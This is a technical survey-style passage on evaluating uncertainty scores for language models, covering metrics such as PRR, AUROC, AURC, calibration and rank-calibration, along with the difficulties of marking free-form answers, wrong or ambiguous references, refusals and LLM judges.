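Malinin and Gales computed the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) by replacing a model's outputs with correct ones, starting with the most uncertain, as if passing them to a human expert, and tracking the error over the whole dataset. Replacing outputs in random order makes the error fall along a straight line. A perfect order replaces all the wrong outputs first, so the error reaches zero as soon as they are gone. PRR is the area between the random line and the score's curve, divided by the area between the random line and the perfect curve.

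A replaced answer stops counting as an error but stays in the total, so this is the AUGRC curve read from the other end. The areas are the ones already computed, and PRR is $(0.20 - 0.12)/(0.20 - 0.08) = 0.67$. With right-or-wrong marks, accuracy cancels out:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{(\text{AUROC} - \frac{1}{2}) \cdot \text{acc} \cdot (1-\text{acc})}{\frac{1}{2} \cdot \text{acc} \cdot (1-\text{acc})} = 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$$

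In this version, then, PRR is AUROC on a different scale.

Other researchers drop the rejected answers and track the mean quality of those the system keeps. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) and *Why Don't You Know?* both do this. The accuracy of the kept answers is one minus the selective risk, so this version of PRR can be computed from AURC. In the example, it is $(0.400 - 0.189)/(0.400 - 0.113) = 0.74$. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the formula in terms of AURC. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) also reports a normalised AURC, which is one minus the same ratio and would be 0.26 here.

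Some papers also calculate the PRR from only the first half of the curve. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses only the first 50% of rejections, since a system that rejects more than half of its outputs is seldom practical. Averaging over the six coverage levels from 100% down to 50% gives the example a PRR of 0.60. The same ten marks in the same order can therefore have a PRR of 0.60, 0.67 or 0.74, depending on the paper's convention.

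The gap also appears in real results. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that passes uncertain decisions to a larger model. They scored 2,411 steps in a simulated household. A GPT-5.2 judge had marked 1,555 of them right and 856 wrong. The AUROC was 0.684 for the perplexity of the agent's chosen action and 0.682 for the sequence probability of its written reasoning. Doubling these and subtracting one gives 0.37 and 0.36, whereas the reported PRRs, computed on kept answers with up to 50% withheld, were 0.399 and 0.279. The two scores rank nearly the same number of pairs correctly, but the reasoning score is worse at placing errors in the half that a system would withhold first.

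### Where the statistics disagree

The table gives all the statistics for several rankings of six right and four wrong answers.

| Marks, in order of rising uncertainty | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC | PRR, all questions | PRR, kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R R R W R R W R W W (the example) | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| R R W R R R R W W W (an early error) | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
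| W R R R R R R W W W (an error in first place) | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| R R R W W W W R R R (errors in the middle) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| R R R R R R W W W W (perfect) | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random order, on average | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ranking with its errors in the middle has an AUROC no better than chance. It still gets a better AURC, and a better PRR on kept answers, than the ranking with an error in first place, which orders three quarters of the pairs correctly. Traub and colleagues consider this a defect because they think a better ranking should never get a worse result when accuracy stays the same.

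I think AURC's preference for the ranking with errors in the middle can be reasonable, depending on how many questions the system has to answer. At 30% coverage, that ranking gives no wrong answers, while the other gets one in three wrong. At 70% coverage, it gets 57% wrong and the other gets 14% wrong. Few people would deploy a question-answering system that refuses 70% of questions, so AUGRC is probably closer to what most people deploying one need.

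Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which scores were in the top three on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, one system did better on AURC than another that had both higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking. The more accurate system made 446 errors, and four very confident ones caused the early peaks in its risk curve. The photographs behind such confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. AURC may therefore be especially sensitive to mistakes in marking answers right or wrong, which also distort AUROC.

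*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* compares two versions of a log-likelihood-based score on ten sets of tasks. One version had the better PRR on all ten sets at both rejection limits tested. The differences in AUROC were small and went in both directions, so a comparison using only AUROC would not have favoured either version.

Someone who knows the required coverage or risk can read the other value off the curve. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which evaluates screening for eye disease, reports the risk at 90% coverage and the largest coverage with a risk of at most 5%. In the ten-answer example, that risk would be 33% and that coverage would be 30%.

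All these statistics treat every error as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage even if one is more confident about its serious errors. Suppose the error in fourth place is a wrong birth year and the one in tenth is a wrong drug dose. If they swap places, the marks are still R R R W R R W R W W and no number in the table changes, but the system now gives the wrong dose at 40% coverage. *UtilityBench* also shows that a measure that accounts for how serious each error is can rank two systems in the opposite order from AURC.

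### Why values for two models are hard to compare

Malinin and Gales present PRR as a way to compare models with different error rates. Accuracy cancels out in their version of the formula, but the comparison still has a problem because each model has its own right and wrong answers.

Suppose further training teaches the model in the example the answers to its two most uncertain questions, and it becomes very sure of them. Both answers change from wrong to right and move to the front, while the other eight stay the same. The order is now R R R R R W R R W R, and accuracy has risen from 60% to 80%. Yet AUROC has fallen from 20/24 (0.83) to 12/16 (0.75), because the errors that were easiest to detect are gone. AUGRC has improved from 0.12 to 0.06, mostly because accuracy is higher.

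A lower AUROC for a stronger model doesn't show that the model has less information about its own errors, because it may only make fewer obvious ones. A fair comparison of two uncertainty scores uses the same answers from the same model and is repeated for several models.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC and the other statistics so far use only the order of the scores. Calibration is about their size: among answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). As *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) explains, one groups answers with similar confidence into bins and compares each bin's average confidence with the share that is right. With $n_b$ answers in bin $b$,

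$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \, \big| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \big|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Computing it does not require grouping answers into bins by confidence.

Suppose the model in the example states 90% confidence for its first five answers and 70% for its last five. It gets four of the first five and two of the last five right, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 30 percentage points, and ECE is 0.20. The table compares this case with two alternatives, and its AUROC values count each tie as half a pair.

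| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for the first five, 70% for the last five | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 80% for the first five, 40% for the last five | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

A model that gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for abstention, since no threshold can separate its answers. Yet its Brier score is slightly better than that of the overconfident model, even though the overconfident model puts most of its errors in the less confident half of its answers. Traub and colleagues criticise the Brier score because it mixes ranking with calibration, so a good score does not guarantee a good ranking.

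Changing 90% and 70% to 80% and 40% corrects the calibration without changing the ranking. Vashurin and colleagues do something similar for raw uncertainty scores, many of which have no upper limit and so can't be used directly to calculate ECE. Using held-out answers of known quality, they fit a curve that converts each score into an expected quality and never rises as uncertainty rises. A simpler method assigns each answer the average quality of its bin, but this can change the answers' ranking and therefore the selective prediction results.

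### Graded quality and rank-calibration

AUROC and ECE require each answer to be labelled right or wrong. Many correctness functions return a grade, such as a word-overlap score between 0 and 1, so the evaluator has to choose a cut-off. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, varied the cut-off on ROUGE-L grades of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to 11,322 TriviaQA questions. A score based on the log-likelihood of the answer looked worse than the other scores when the cut-off was below 0.2, and better than all of them when it was above 0.8. There is no principled way to set the cut-off, and Vashurin and colleagues note that researchers choose it rather arbitrarily, so AUROC values from different papers can't be compared.

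*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) avoids the cut-off by comparing pairs of answers and measuring how often the one with the larger error also has the higher uncertainty. PRR also works with grades, but it then no longer equals twice AUROC minus one. Malinin and Gales used PRR for translation and speech recognition. In clean recordings of read speech, a few badly transcribed sentences cause much of the total error, so rejecting sentences by a perfect uncertainty score lowers the error much more than rejecting them at random. Quality varies more evenly across translations, so even a perfect uncertainty score improves little on random rejection.

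Huang and colleagues propose rank-calibration, which asks whether expected quality falls whenever uncertainty rises. Let $\text{reg}(u)$ be the average quality of answers with uncertainty $u$. The rank-calibration error is

$$\text{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_{U}\Big[\,\big|\,P(\text{reg}(U') \ge \text{reg}(U)) - P(U' \le U)\,\big|\,\Big]$$

where $U$ and $U'$ are the uncertainty scores of two randomly chosen answers. The first probability is the share of answers whose expected quality is at least as high as that of the answer in question, and the second is the share whose uncertainty is at least as low. An answer at the boundary of the least uncertain 10% should also be at the boundary of the best 10% in expected quality.

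To estimate this, Huang and colleagues sort the answers from least to most uncertain, divide them into equal groups, and compare each group's rank by uncertainty with its rank by share of right answers. In the ten-answer example, the five groups of two have 100%, 50%, 100%, 50% and 0% right answers. For the second group, one of the four other groups has lower uncertainty and three have at least as large a share of right answers, so the gap is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The five gaps are 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.20.

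The perfect ranking, R R R R R R W W W W, also gets 0.20. RCE's definition requires expected quality to keep falling throughout the ranking, but in a perfect ranking of right and wrong answers it falls only once. RCE is therefore a doubtful replacement for AUROC when answers are marked only right or wrong. It makes more sense for graded quality, which can fall gradually.

Rank-calibration is weaker than ordinary calibration because it doesn't depend on the scale of the score. When answers are marked right or wrong, any rank-calibrated uncertainty score can be turned into a calibrated confidence by applying a decreasing function. Huang and colleagues prove that a confidence score can have any combination of rank-calibration error (RCE) and expected calibration error (ECE), each above 0 and at most 1/2.

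Rank-calibration error (RCE) needs no cut-off between right and wrong answers, but it still depends on how the answers are graded. For Llama-2-7b-chat on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the RCE of the uncertainty score Deg was 0.065 when a BERT model graded the answers by similarity and 0.303 when METEOR graded them by matching words. Huang and colleagues had no budget for human grading, and they say the statistical behaviour of their estimate still needs a thorough analysis.

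### How many questions a comparison needs

All of these statistics vary with which questions happen to be in the test set. A standard approximation gives the size of this variation for AUROC. The table assumes a true AUROC of 0.80.

| Questions | Wrong answers | 95% margin of error for AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | ±0.09 |
| 100 | 8 | ±0.19 |
| 250 | 100 | ±0.06 |
| 1,000 | 400 | ±0.03 |
| 2,000 | 800 | ±0.02 |
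| 2,000 | 100 | ±0.05 |

The precision of an estimate depends as much on the number of wrong answers as on the number of questions. Testing a model that makes 100 errors on 2,000 questions gives about as precise an estimate as testing one that makes 100 errors on 250. Accurate models therefore need much larger test sets.

Test sizes vary widely. Vashurin and colleagues use up to 2,000 questions for most of their datasets. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), a study of models that look up documents before answering, uses 100 to 250 per dataset. It treats small differences in AUROC as descriptive unless they recur across several kinds of score or are consistent with individual cases.

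The margins in the table are for one score at a time. Two scores computed on the same answers tend to rise or fall together when the questions change, so the margin for their difference is often smaller. Researchers usually estimate it with a paired bootstrap. They draw as many questions as the test set has, with replacement, compute the statistic for both scores on that draw and record the difference. After perhaps 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. *Beyond Accuracy* does this for its comparisons, and *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* for its two main ones. Overlapping intervals for the separate scores don't show that the difference is due to chance.

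Comparing many scores can also produce false positives. Sixteen scores make 120 pairs, and if all sixteen were equally good, about six pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. Traub and colleagues correct for this in their rankings, but *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* does not, and it doesn't use its full grid of results for significance tests.

Zhou and colleagues show that the usual estimates of AURC are biased, although the bias disappears as the sample grows.

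A bootstrap over questions captures only the variation from the choice of questions. Every draw reuses the same correctness labels, so if a judge wrongly accepts long answers, that bias affects all 1,000 draws, and the confidence interval can be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

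## Why free-form answers are hard to mark

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing two letters. Free-form answers are harder to mark because a correct one can be worded in many ways, and a wrong one may differ from the reference answer by a single digit. Reference answers can also be wrong or incomplete, some questions have several right answers, and models sometimes decline to answer. Evaluators handle these cases differently, so the same answers can get different correctness labels in different papers.

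### When a right answer differs from the reference

Paraphrase is the most familiar problem. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a question asking for one element shown on a topographic map. The model answered "elevation" and the reference answer was "relief". These mean much the same on a map but share no words. "Rivers" would also have been correct, since the question asks for any one element.

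Extra detail makes marking even harder. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model identified Jane Austen as the author and gave 1813 as the year of publication, while the reference answer was only "1813". A person would readily accept this. The correct mark is less clear if the added detail is false. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026), annotators accepted any answer that contained a reference answer. They did not have to check the answer's other claims, unless these were so irrational that they spoiled the whole response. Under this rule, an answer with the right year and the wrong author would count as correct.

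Markers of numerical answers have to decide how much error to allow. The original marking instructions for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, required a number to be correct to the last significant figure. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, so 8,333 was marked wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) replaced this rule with an accepted range for each question, and 8,333 is now marked correct. Small counts must still match exactly, but medium-sized quantities can usually be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. On the same 1,073 questions, the change raised the headline score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%.

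### Rules that compare words

Exact match, the strictest rule, converts the answer and the reference to lower case, removes surrounding spaces and accepts the answer only if the two are then identical. A looser version accepts any answer that contains the reference. This version accepts correct answers written as full sentences, but it also accepts "It is not Paris" when the reference is "Paris".

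Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision ($P$) is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, and recall ($R$) is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low.

ROUGE-L, originally a measure for summaries, also takes word order into account. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this series has $\ell$ words, the answer $n$ words and the reference $m$ words, precision is $\ell/n$, recall is $\ell/m$, and

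$$\text{ROUGE-L F1} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

If there are several references, evaluators usually take the highest score. They then use a threshold to turn the score into a label. *The Illusion of Progress* uses a common threshold and labels an answer correct if its ROUGE-L F1 is at least 0.3.

Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". The texts share one word, so the word-overlap F1 score is $2/(1+6) = 0.29$ and the answer counts as wrong. If the reference is "1912 Olympic Games" and the model answers "1908 Olympic Games", the texts share two of their three words, so the score is $4/6 = 0.67$ and the answer counts as right.

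The table includes the two examples above, another from *The Illusion of Progress* about the number of episodes in a television season, and an invented one about a football match. Capitals and punctuation don't affect the scores.

| Reference | Answer | Truth | Token F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | Right | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
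| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | Right | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Relief | Elevation | Right | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1912 Olympic Games | 1908 Olympic Games | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Germany beat Brazil | Brazil beat Germany | Wrong | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With a threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L F1 gives all six answers the wrong label. No other threshold would separate the right answers from the wrong ones, because every wrong answer in the table scores higher than every right one. Exact match rejects all six answers, including the three right ones.

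ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 does much better here, getting five of the six right. It accepts an answer only if all the words of the reference appear in it in order. Santilli and colleagues compared several correctness functions with human labels on 450 answers, each marked by four people. This rule matched the human labels better than any other word- or embedding-based rule they tested, though less well than judges did. However, a model can satisfy it by listing many guesses, one of which is right.

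BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures how many of the answer's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the answer's $k$-word sequences that occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. If an answer has fewer than four words, it contains no four-word sequence, and common implementations set $p_4$ to practically zero. Even the answer "Paris" then scores close to zero against the reference "Paris", unless the evaluator turns on a correction called smoothing. This makes BLEU poorly suited to trivia questions with short answers.

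### What a threshold does to long and short answers

If an answer contains the whole reference, then $\ell = m$ and its ROUGE-L F1 depends only on length. It reaches a threshold $t$ as long as

$$n \le m\left(\frac{2}{t} - 1\right)$$

The table shows how many words such an answer can have. The last column gives the number of words that a three-word answer must share, in the same order, with a three-word reference to pass.

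| Threshold | Longest accepted answer, one-word reference | Longest accepted answer, three-word reference | Shared words needed, three against three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 57 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

With a lower ROUGE threshold, more correct answers written as full sentences are accepted, but so are more wrong answers that closely resemble the reference. The papers Ilia and Aziz survey include some that use ROUGE-L thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, and others that apply a threshold of 0.3 to a ROUGE measure.

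The length of an answer can greatly affect whether it is marked right. *The Illusion of Progress* had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer 3,610 real Google search questions from the NQ-Open dataset. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 marked 7.8% of the answers right, while a judge marked 39.0% of the same answers right. The prompt had asked for the briefest possible answer, but the model often ignored this. When the prompt also included five sample questions with short answers, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%, so much of the gap came from the format of the answers. The ROUGE-L rule can also mark too many answers right. On SQuAD, with sample answers in the prompt, it marked 22.0% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers right, while the judge marked 18.3% right.

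The best threshold depends on how wordy the answers are, so researchers cannot simply copy one from another paper. Santilli and colleagues found that it also varied between tasks, and that a badly chosen threshold could give nearly every answer the same label. In the comparison by Ilia and Aziz, ROUGE-L at 0.1 was among the rules that best matched human labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. ROUGE-L at 0.3 ranked in the middle, and exact match and BLEU at 0.6 were among the worst. A low threshold probably works on TriviaQA because a wrong answer tends to name a different person or place, which often shares no words with the reference. It would work badly for questions about years or quantities if the answers repeated the words around the number.

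### Comparing meanings with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. To mark an answer, the evaluator computes embeddings for the answer and the reference and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. BERTScore instead matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities.

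Measures of semantic similarity can score "elevation" as close to "relief", but they can also give a high score to two answers that disagree on a fact. For example, "23 episodes" and "24 episodes" are close in meaning, but they can't both be the correct count. The threshold for accepting an answer is also a choice, and earlier papers have set it at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 for sentence embeddings.

Comparing embeddings is not reliably better than counting shared words. *The Illusion of Progress* tested how well several measures separated answers that a judge had marked right from those it had marked wrong, on three datasets. ROUGE, which counts shared words, had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama's answers and 0.83 for Mistral's. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, had 0.77 and 0.73, and BLEU, which also counts shared words, had 0.62 and 0.68. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold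 cannot explain why BERTScore did worse than ROUGE. All these figures assume that the judge's labels are correct.

### What researchers use, and how far people agree

Ilia and Aziz surveyed papers from 2020 to March 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They searched titles for words such as "uncertainty" and "calibration", found about 600 papers and narrowed these down by hand to 67 that evaluate uncertainty scores on generated text. Some papers mark answers in more than one way, so the shares of papers using each method add up to more than 100%.

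| Way of marking answers | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 26 | 38.8% |
| Word overlap, such as ROUGE-L | 19 | 28.3% |
| Exact or approximate match | 14 | 20.9% |
| Similarity of meaning, such as embeddings | 11 | 16.4% |
| Could not be identified | 7 | 10.4% |
| Human labels | 6 | 9.0% |

Of the 61 papers that Ilia and Aziz count as using automated marking, only 14 checked it against human labels. The other 47 provide no direct evidence that the labels are right for their model, dataset and prompt. The survey covers a single archive, though Ilia and Aziz saw the same pattern in a small number of papers from elsewhere.

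Human labels are the usual standard for checking automated ones, but people also disagree. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each person assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

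Ilia and Aziz both marked the same 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, and another 100 on ambiguous questions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on the ambiguous questions. If each marked 60% of answers as correct, they would agree 52% of the time by chance, and these values would correspond to about 6 and 12 disagreements per hundred answers. Because they were marking for their own study and shared written guidelines, people outside the project might agree less often.

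*The Illusion of Progress* reports agreement of kappa 0.80 among three annotators who marked 200 of Mistral's answers. The sample was harder than usual because it contained many answers on which ROUGE-L and a judge disagreed. Of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong, people considered only 40% wrong. ROUGE-L would probably have done better on a random sample.

### Wrong and incomplete references

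These rules, and the people who check them, usually compare the answer with a reference. Every SimpleQA question comes with at least two web sources supplied by different people. Haas and colleagues still found many problems when they compared the references with those sources and with the results of models that could search the web. Starting from 1,218 questions, they dropped 101 that were clearly ambiguous or had sources pointing to different answers, then another 44 because numerical answers in the sources differed from the reference by more than 5%. In total, they dropped 12% of the questions for these reasons.

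This 12% only approximates the rate of wrong references, because it includes questions that were merely unclear and leaves out references that Haas and colleagues corrected and kept. The 1,218 questions were also a biased selection from the original 4,326. When removing duplicates and balancing topics, Haas and colleagues had preferred questions that three leading models all got wrong. This made questions with wrong references more likely to be kept, because a correct answer to such a question is marked wrong. The rate in the full dataset is therefore probably lower.

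Reference errors matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the apparent mistakes. Suppose 5% of the reference answers to 1,000 questions are wrong, and a strong model makes 50 real mistakes on the other 950. If it answers the 50 questions with faulty references correctly, it will be marked wrong on 100 questions, half of which it got right. A good uncertainty score would be low on those 50 correct answers, and this would lower its measured performance.

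Some references are incomplete. SimpleQA had date questions whose references were too precise or not precise enough for the question, such as a full date for a question about a month and year. A reference can also leave out an alternative name or a second valid answer. Adding references helps, but nobody can list every acceptable answer to a question like the one about the topographic map.

### Questions with several right answers

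AmbigQA is a dataset of questions that people typed into a search engine, with separate answers for the different ways of reading each one. Its creators found that more than half of such questions were ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives an example from the dataset, which asks what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. The answer could be an anagram or dyslexia.

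Staliūnaitė and colleagues give a figure of about 16% for the share of ambiguous questions in TriviaQA, where each question is supposed to have one answer. Their own labels, which come from a language model, seem to put the share much higher, because the accuracies they report for ambiguous questions, clear questions and the whole set are consistent only if nearly half of the questions were labelled ambiguous. The measured rate of ambiguity evidently depends a good deal on who or what labels the questions.

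Ambiguity affects both the uncertainty score and the correctness label. Suppose a model answers "anagram" in five samples and "dyslexia" in the other five. Its semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, which suggests that it is unsure. If the dataset accepts both answers, every sample is correct, and the high uncertainty looks like a false alarm. If the dataset lists only "anagram", half of the samples count as wrong, and the uncertainty looks justified.

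Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain this mathematically. They compare two medical questions. Someone with type 1 diabetes lacks one hormone, insulin, but someone with type 2 diabetes might take any of several medications. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over answers with different meanings, and $p$ the model's distribution. Then

$$\underbrace{\text{CE}(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

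The cross-entropy on the left measures total uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of the true distribution, which comes from the question and would remain even with a perfect model. Epistemic uncertainty is the distance between the model's distribution and the true one, which a better model could remove.

If a question has only one right answer $y^*$, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is $-\log p(y^*)$. High entropy then always means that the model gives probability to wrong answers. For example, a model that spreads its probability evenly over three answers gives the right one at most a third, so its epistemic uncertainty is at least 1.10 nats.

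Low entropy is less conclusive, since the model may be sure of a wrong answer. But a model that was often sure of wrong answers would have a high average loss, and Tomov and colleagues derive a bound from this. For example, suppose the average loss is 0.3 nats and the entropy is at most 0.20 nats on half of the questions. On at least 80% of that half, the model must give the right answer a probability of 95% or more. This helps explain why entropy works well on ordinary trivia questions.

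These guarantees no longer hold when a question has several right answers. One question used by Tomov and colleagues asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, which consists of heat, fuel and oxygen. They estimate the true distribution of answers from how often the facts occur together in text, and get 35%, 36% and 29%. A model that matches these shares has an entropy of 1.1 nats but no epistemic uncertainty. If the question had only one right answer, the same distribution would mean high epistemic uncertainty. They prove that no formula based only on the model's own distribution can tell such cases apart.

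Combining several models does not solve the problem. A common method treats disagreement between models as epistemic uncertainty, but models can disagree completely while their average prediction is close to the truth. This happens if one model always answers "heat", another "fuel" and a third "oxygen".

Tomov and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on two datasets with true distributions estimated in this way, and found that the scores did little better than chance. They were testing whether a score tracks the distance between the model's distribution and the true one, but abstention only requires a score that indicates whether the answer is right. A model that answers "heat" 98% of the time and gives the other two answers 1% of the time each is 1.9 nats away from the true distribution, yet all its answers are right. Its entropy is only 0.11 nats, which is misleading as a measure of that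 distance but suitable for deciding whether to abstain.

### Measuring the effect on selective prediction

*Why Don't You Know?* is closer to what abstention requires, because it marks each answer right or wrong. It uses 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, the first question has one right answer, the second has several, any of which is accepted, and the third lacks the context needed to answer it. A language model helped write the questions, and people checked or edited each one. The table gives prediction rejection ratios averaged over five models. The ratios are computed on the answers that are kept when up to 75% are withheld.

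| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

On average, all 16 scores in the study did worse on questions with several right answers than on questions with one, although they remained well above zero, the value for a random score. The models were about equally accurate on both kinds of question, so accuracy does not explain the drop. If a model divides its probability equally among $N$ valid answers, each answer has a probability of $1/N$ and an uncertainty of $\log N$, even though the model gives no probability to wrong answers. The scores of right answers then overlap with those of wrong ones. For one of the five models, Qwen-2.5-14B,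 however, seven of the 16 scores did slightly better on questions with several right answers.

Unclear questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked what the user meant. Instead, they chose one interpretation and answered with less uncertainty than they showed on ordinary mistakes. The marking rule accepted only a request for clarification and treated any definite answer as wrong, even one that matched the original reference, so nearly all the models' answers to these questions counted as wrong. The evaluation therefore partly tested whether the scores could detect unclear questions, which is useful but different from detecting false answers.

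Under the most lenient rule, both answers to a disputed yes-or-no question can be marked correct. One dataset of such questions accepts both "yes" and "no" to whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested five models on this dataset, and all five scored 100% on the questions with two accepted answers, but between 17% and 56% on those with one. Because either answer to a two-answer question is marked correct, any uncertainty about it counts as a false alarm.

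If ambiguity makes uncertainty scores misleading, telling the system which questions are ambiguous should help. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a small network to predict ambiguity and combined its output with each uncertainty score. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, this raised the prediction rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.641 to as much as 0.761. Using the labels that the network had learned to predict, which came from a language model, raised it only to 0.673. For another score, based on repeated prompting, the ratio rose from 0.204 to 0.569 with predicted ambiguity but did not improve with the labels. The network must therefore also have detected other signs of error, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from recognising ambiguity.

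### Refusals

A model that writes "I don't know" has given neither a right answer nor a false one. Under the definition of coverage used so far, this is an abstention, but many evaluations count it as an error. Ilia and Aziz told their annotators to mark refusals as wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* uses a judge that can return "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse", and then merges the last two labels.

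Haas and colleagues count refusals separately and report accuracy both over all questions and over attempted questions only. The two measures can rank models differently. On *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and GPT-4o attempted 97.0%. GPT-4o was more accurate over all questions (34.4% against 19.2%), but Claude Opus 4 was more accurate over attempted questions (54.1% against 35.5%). The headline score, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, was 34.9% for GPT-4o and 28.3% for Claude Opus 4.

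How often a model refuses can depend on details of the prompt. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 139 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions with a plain prompt, and 692 when the prompt included five sample questions with answers. Its accuracy, as marked by the judge, was 43.2% with the plain prompt and 29.2% with the samples. Leaving out the refusals would raise these to about 45% and 36%, and shrink the difference from 14 percentage points to 9.

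The treatment of refusals can also decide whether an uncertainty score looks good. Suppose a model gives 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and refuses 40 questions. When a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the score gives the wrong answer higher uncertainty 80% of the time. If the evaluator drops the refusals, AUROC is 0.80. If refusals count as wrong, AUROC also depends on their uncertainty scores. Semantic entropy, for example, is zero when all the samples for a question say "I don't know", because they have the same meaning. If every refusal had lower uncertainty than every right answer, AUROC would fall to 0.27, and if every refusal had higher uncertainty, it would rise to 0.93. In all three cases, the score is equally good at detecting wrong answers among the questions the model answered.

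For abstention, it makes more sense to leave refusals out of the ranking and count them as unanswered when calculating coverage. This requires recognising them, which is difficult. After having a judge mark each response ten times, Haas and colleagues read the responses on which its verdicts varied most. Many of these hedged or pushed back without quite refusing. Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department (the reference answer was seven), a model replied that the show gives no exact number but makes clear that it was a long time.

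Haas and colleagues therefore wrote more detailed rules. A response that offers several candidates counts as not attempted unless it commits to one. This stops a model from earning credit by listing guesses until one is right. "Around 100k" also counts as not attempted if the reference answer is 120,000 and the accepted range is narrow, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. But a response that settles on a wrong name is marked as an error, however much doubt it expresses.

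## Language models as judges of correctness

A language model can recognise "elevation" as an acceptable answer when the reference answer is "relief", which word-overlap metrics cannot do. On short factual answers, recent judges agree with people about 90% of the time or more. Their remaining errors are often mostly of one kind, either accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones, depending on the judge, its instructions and the reference answers.

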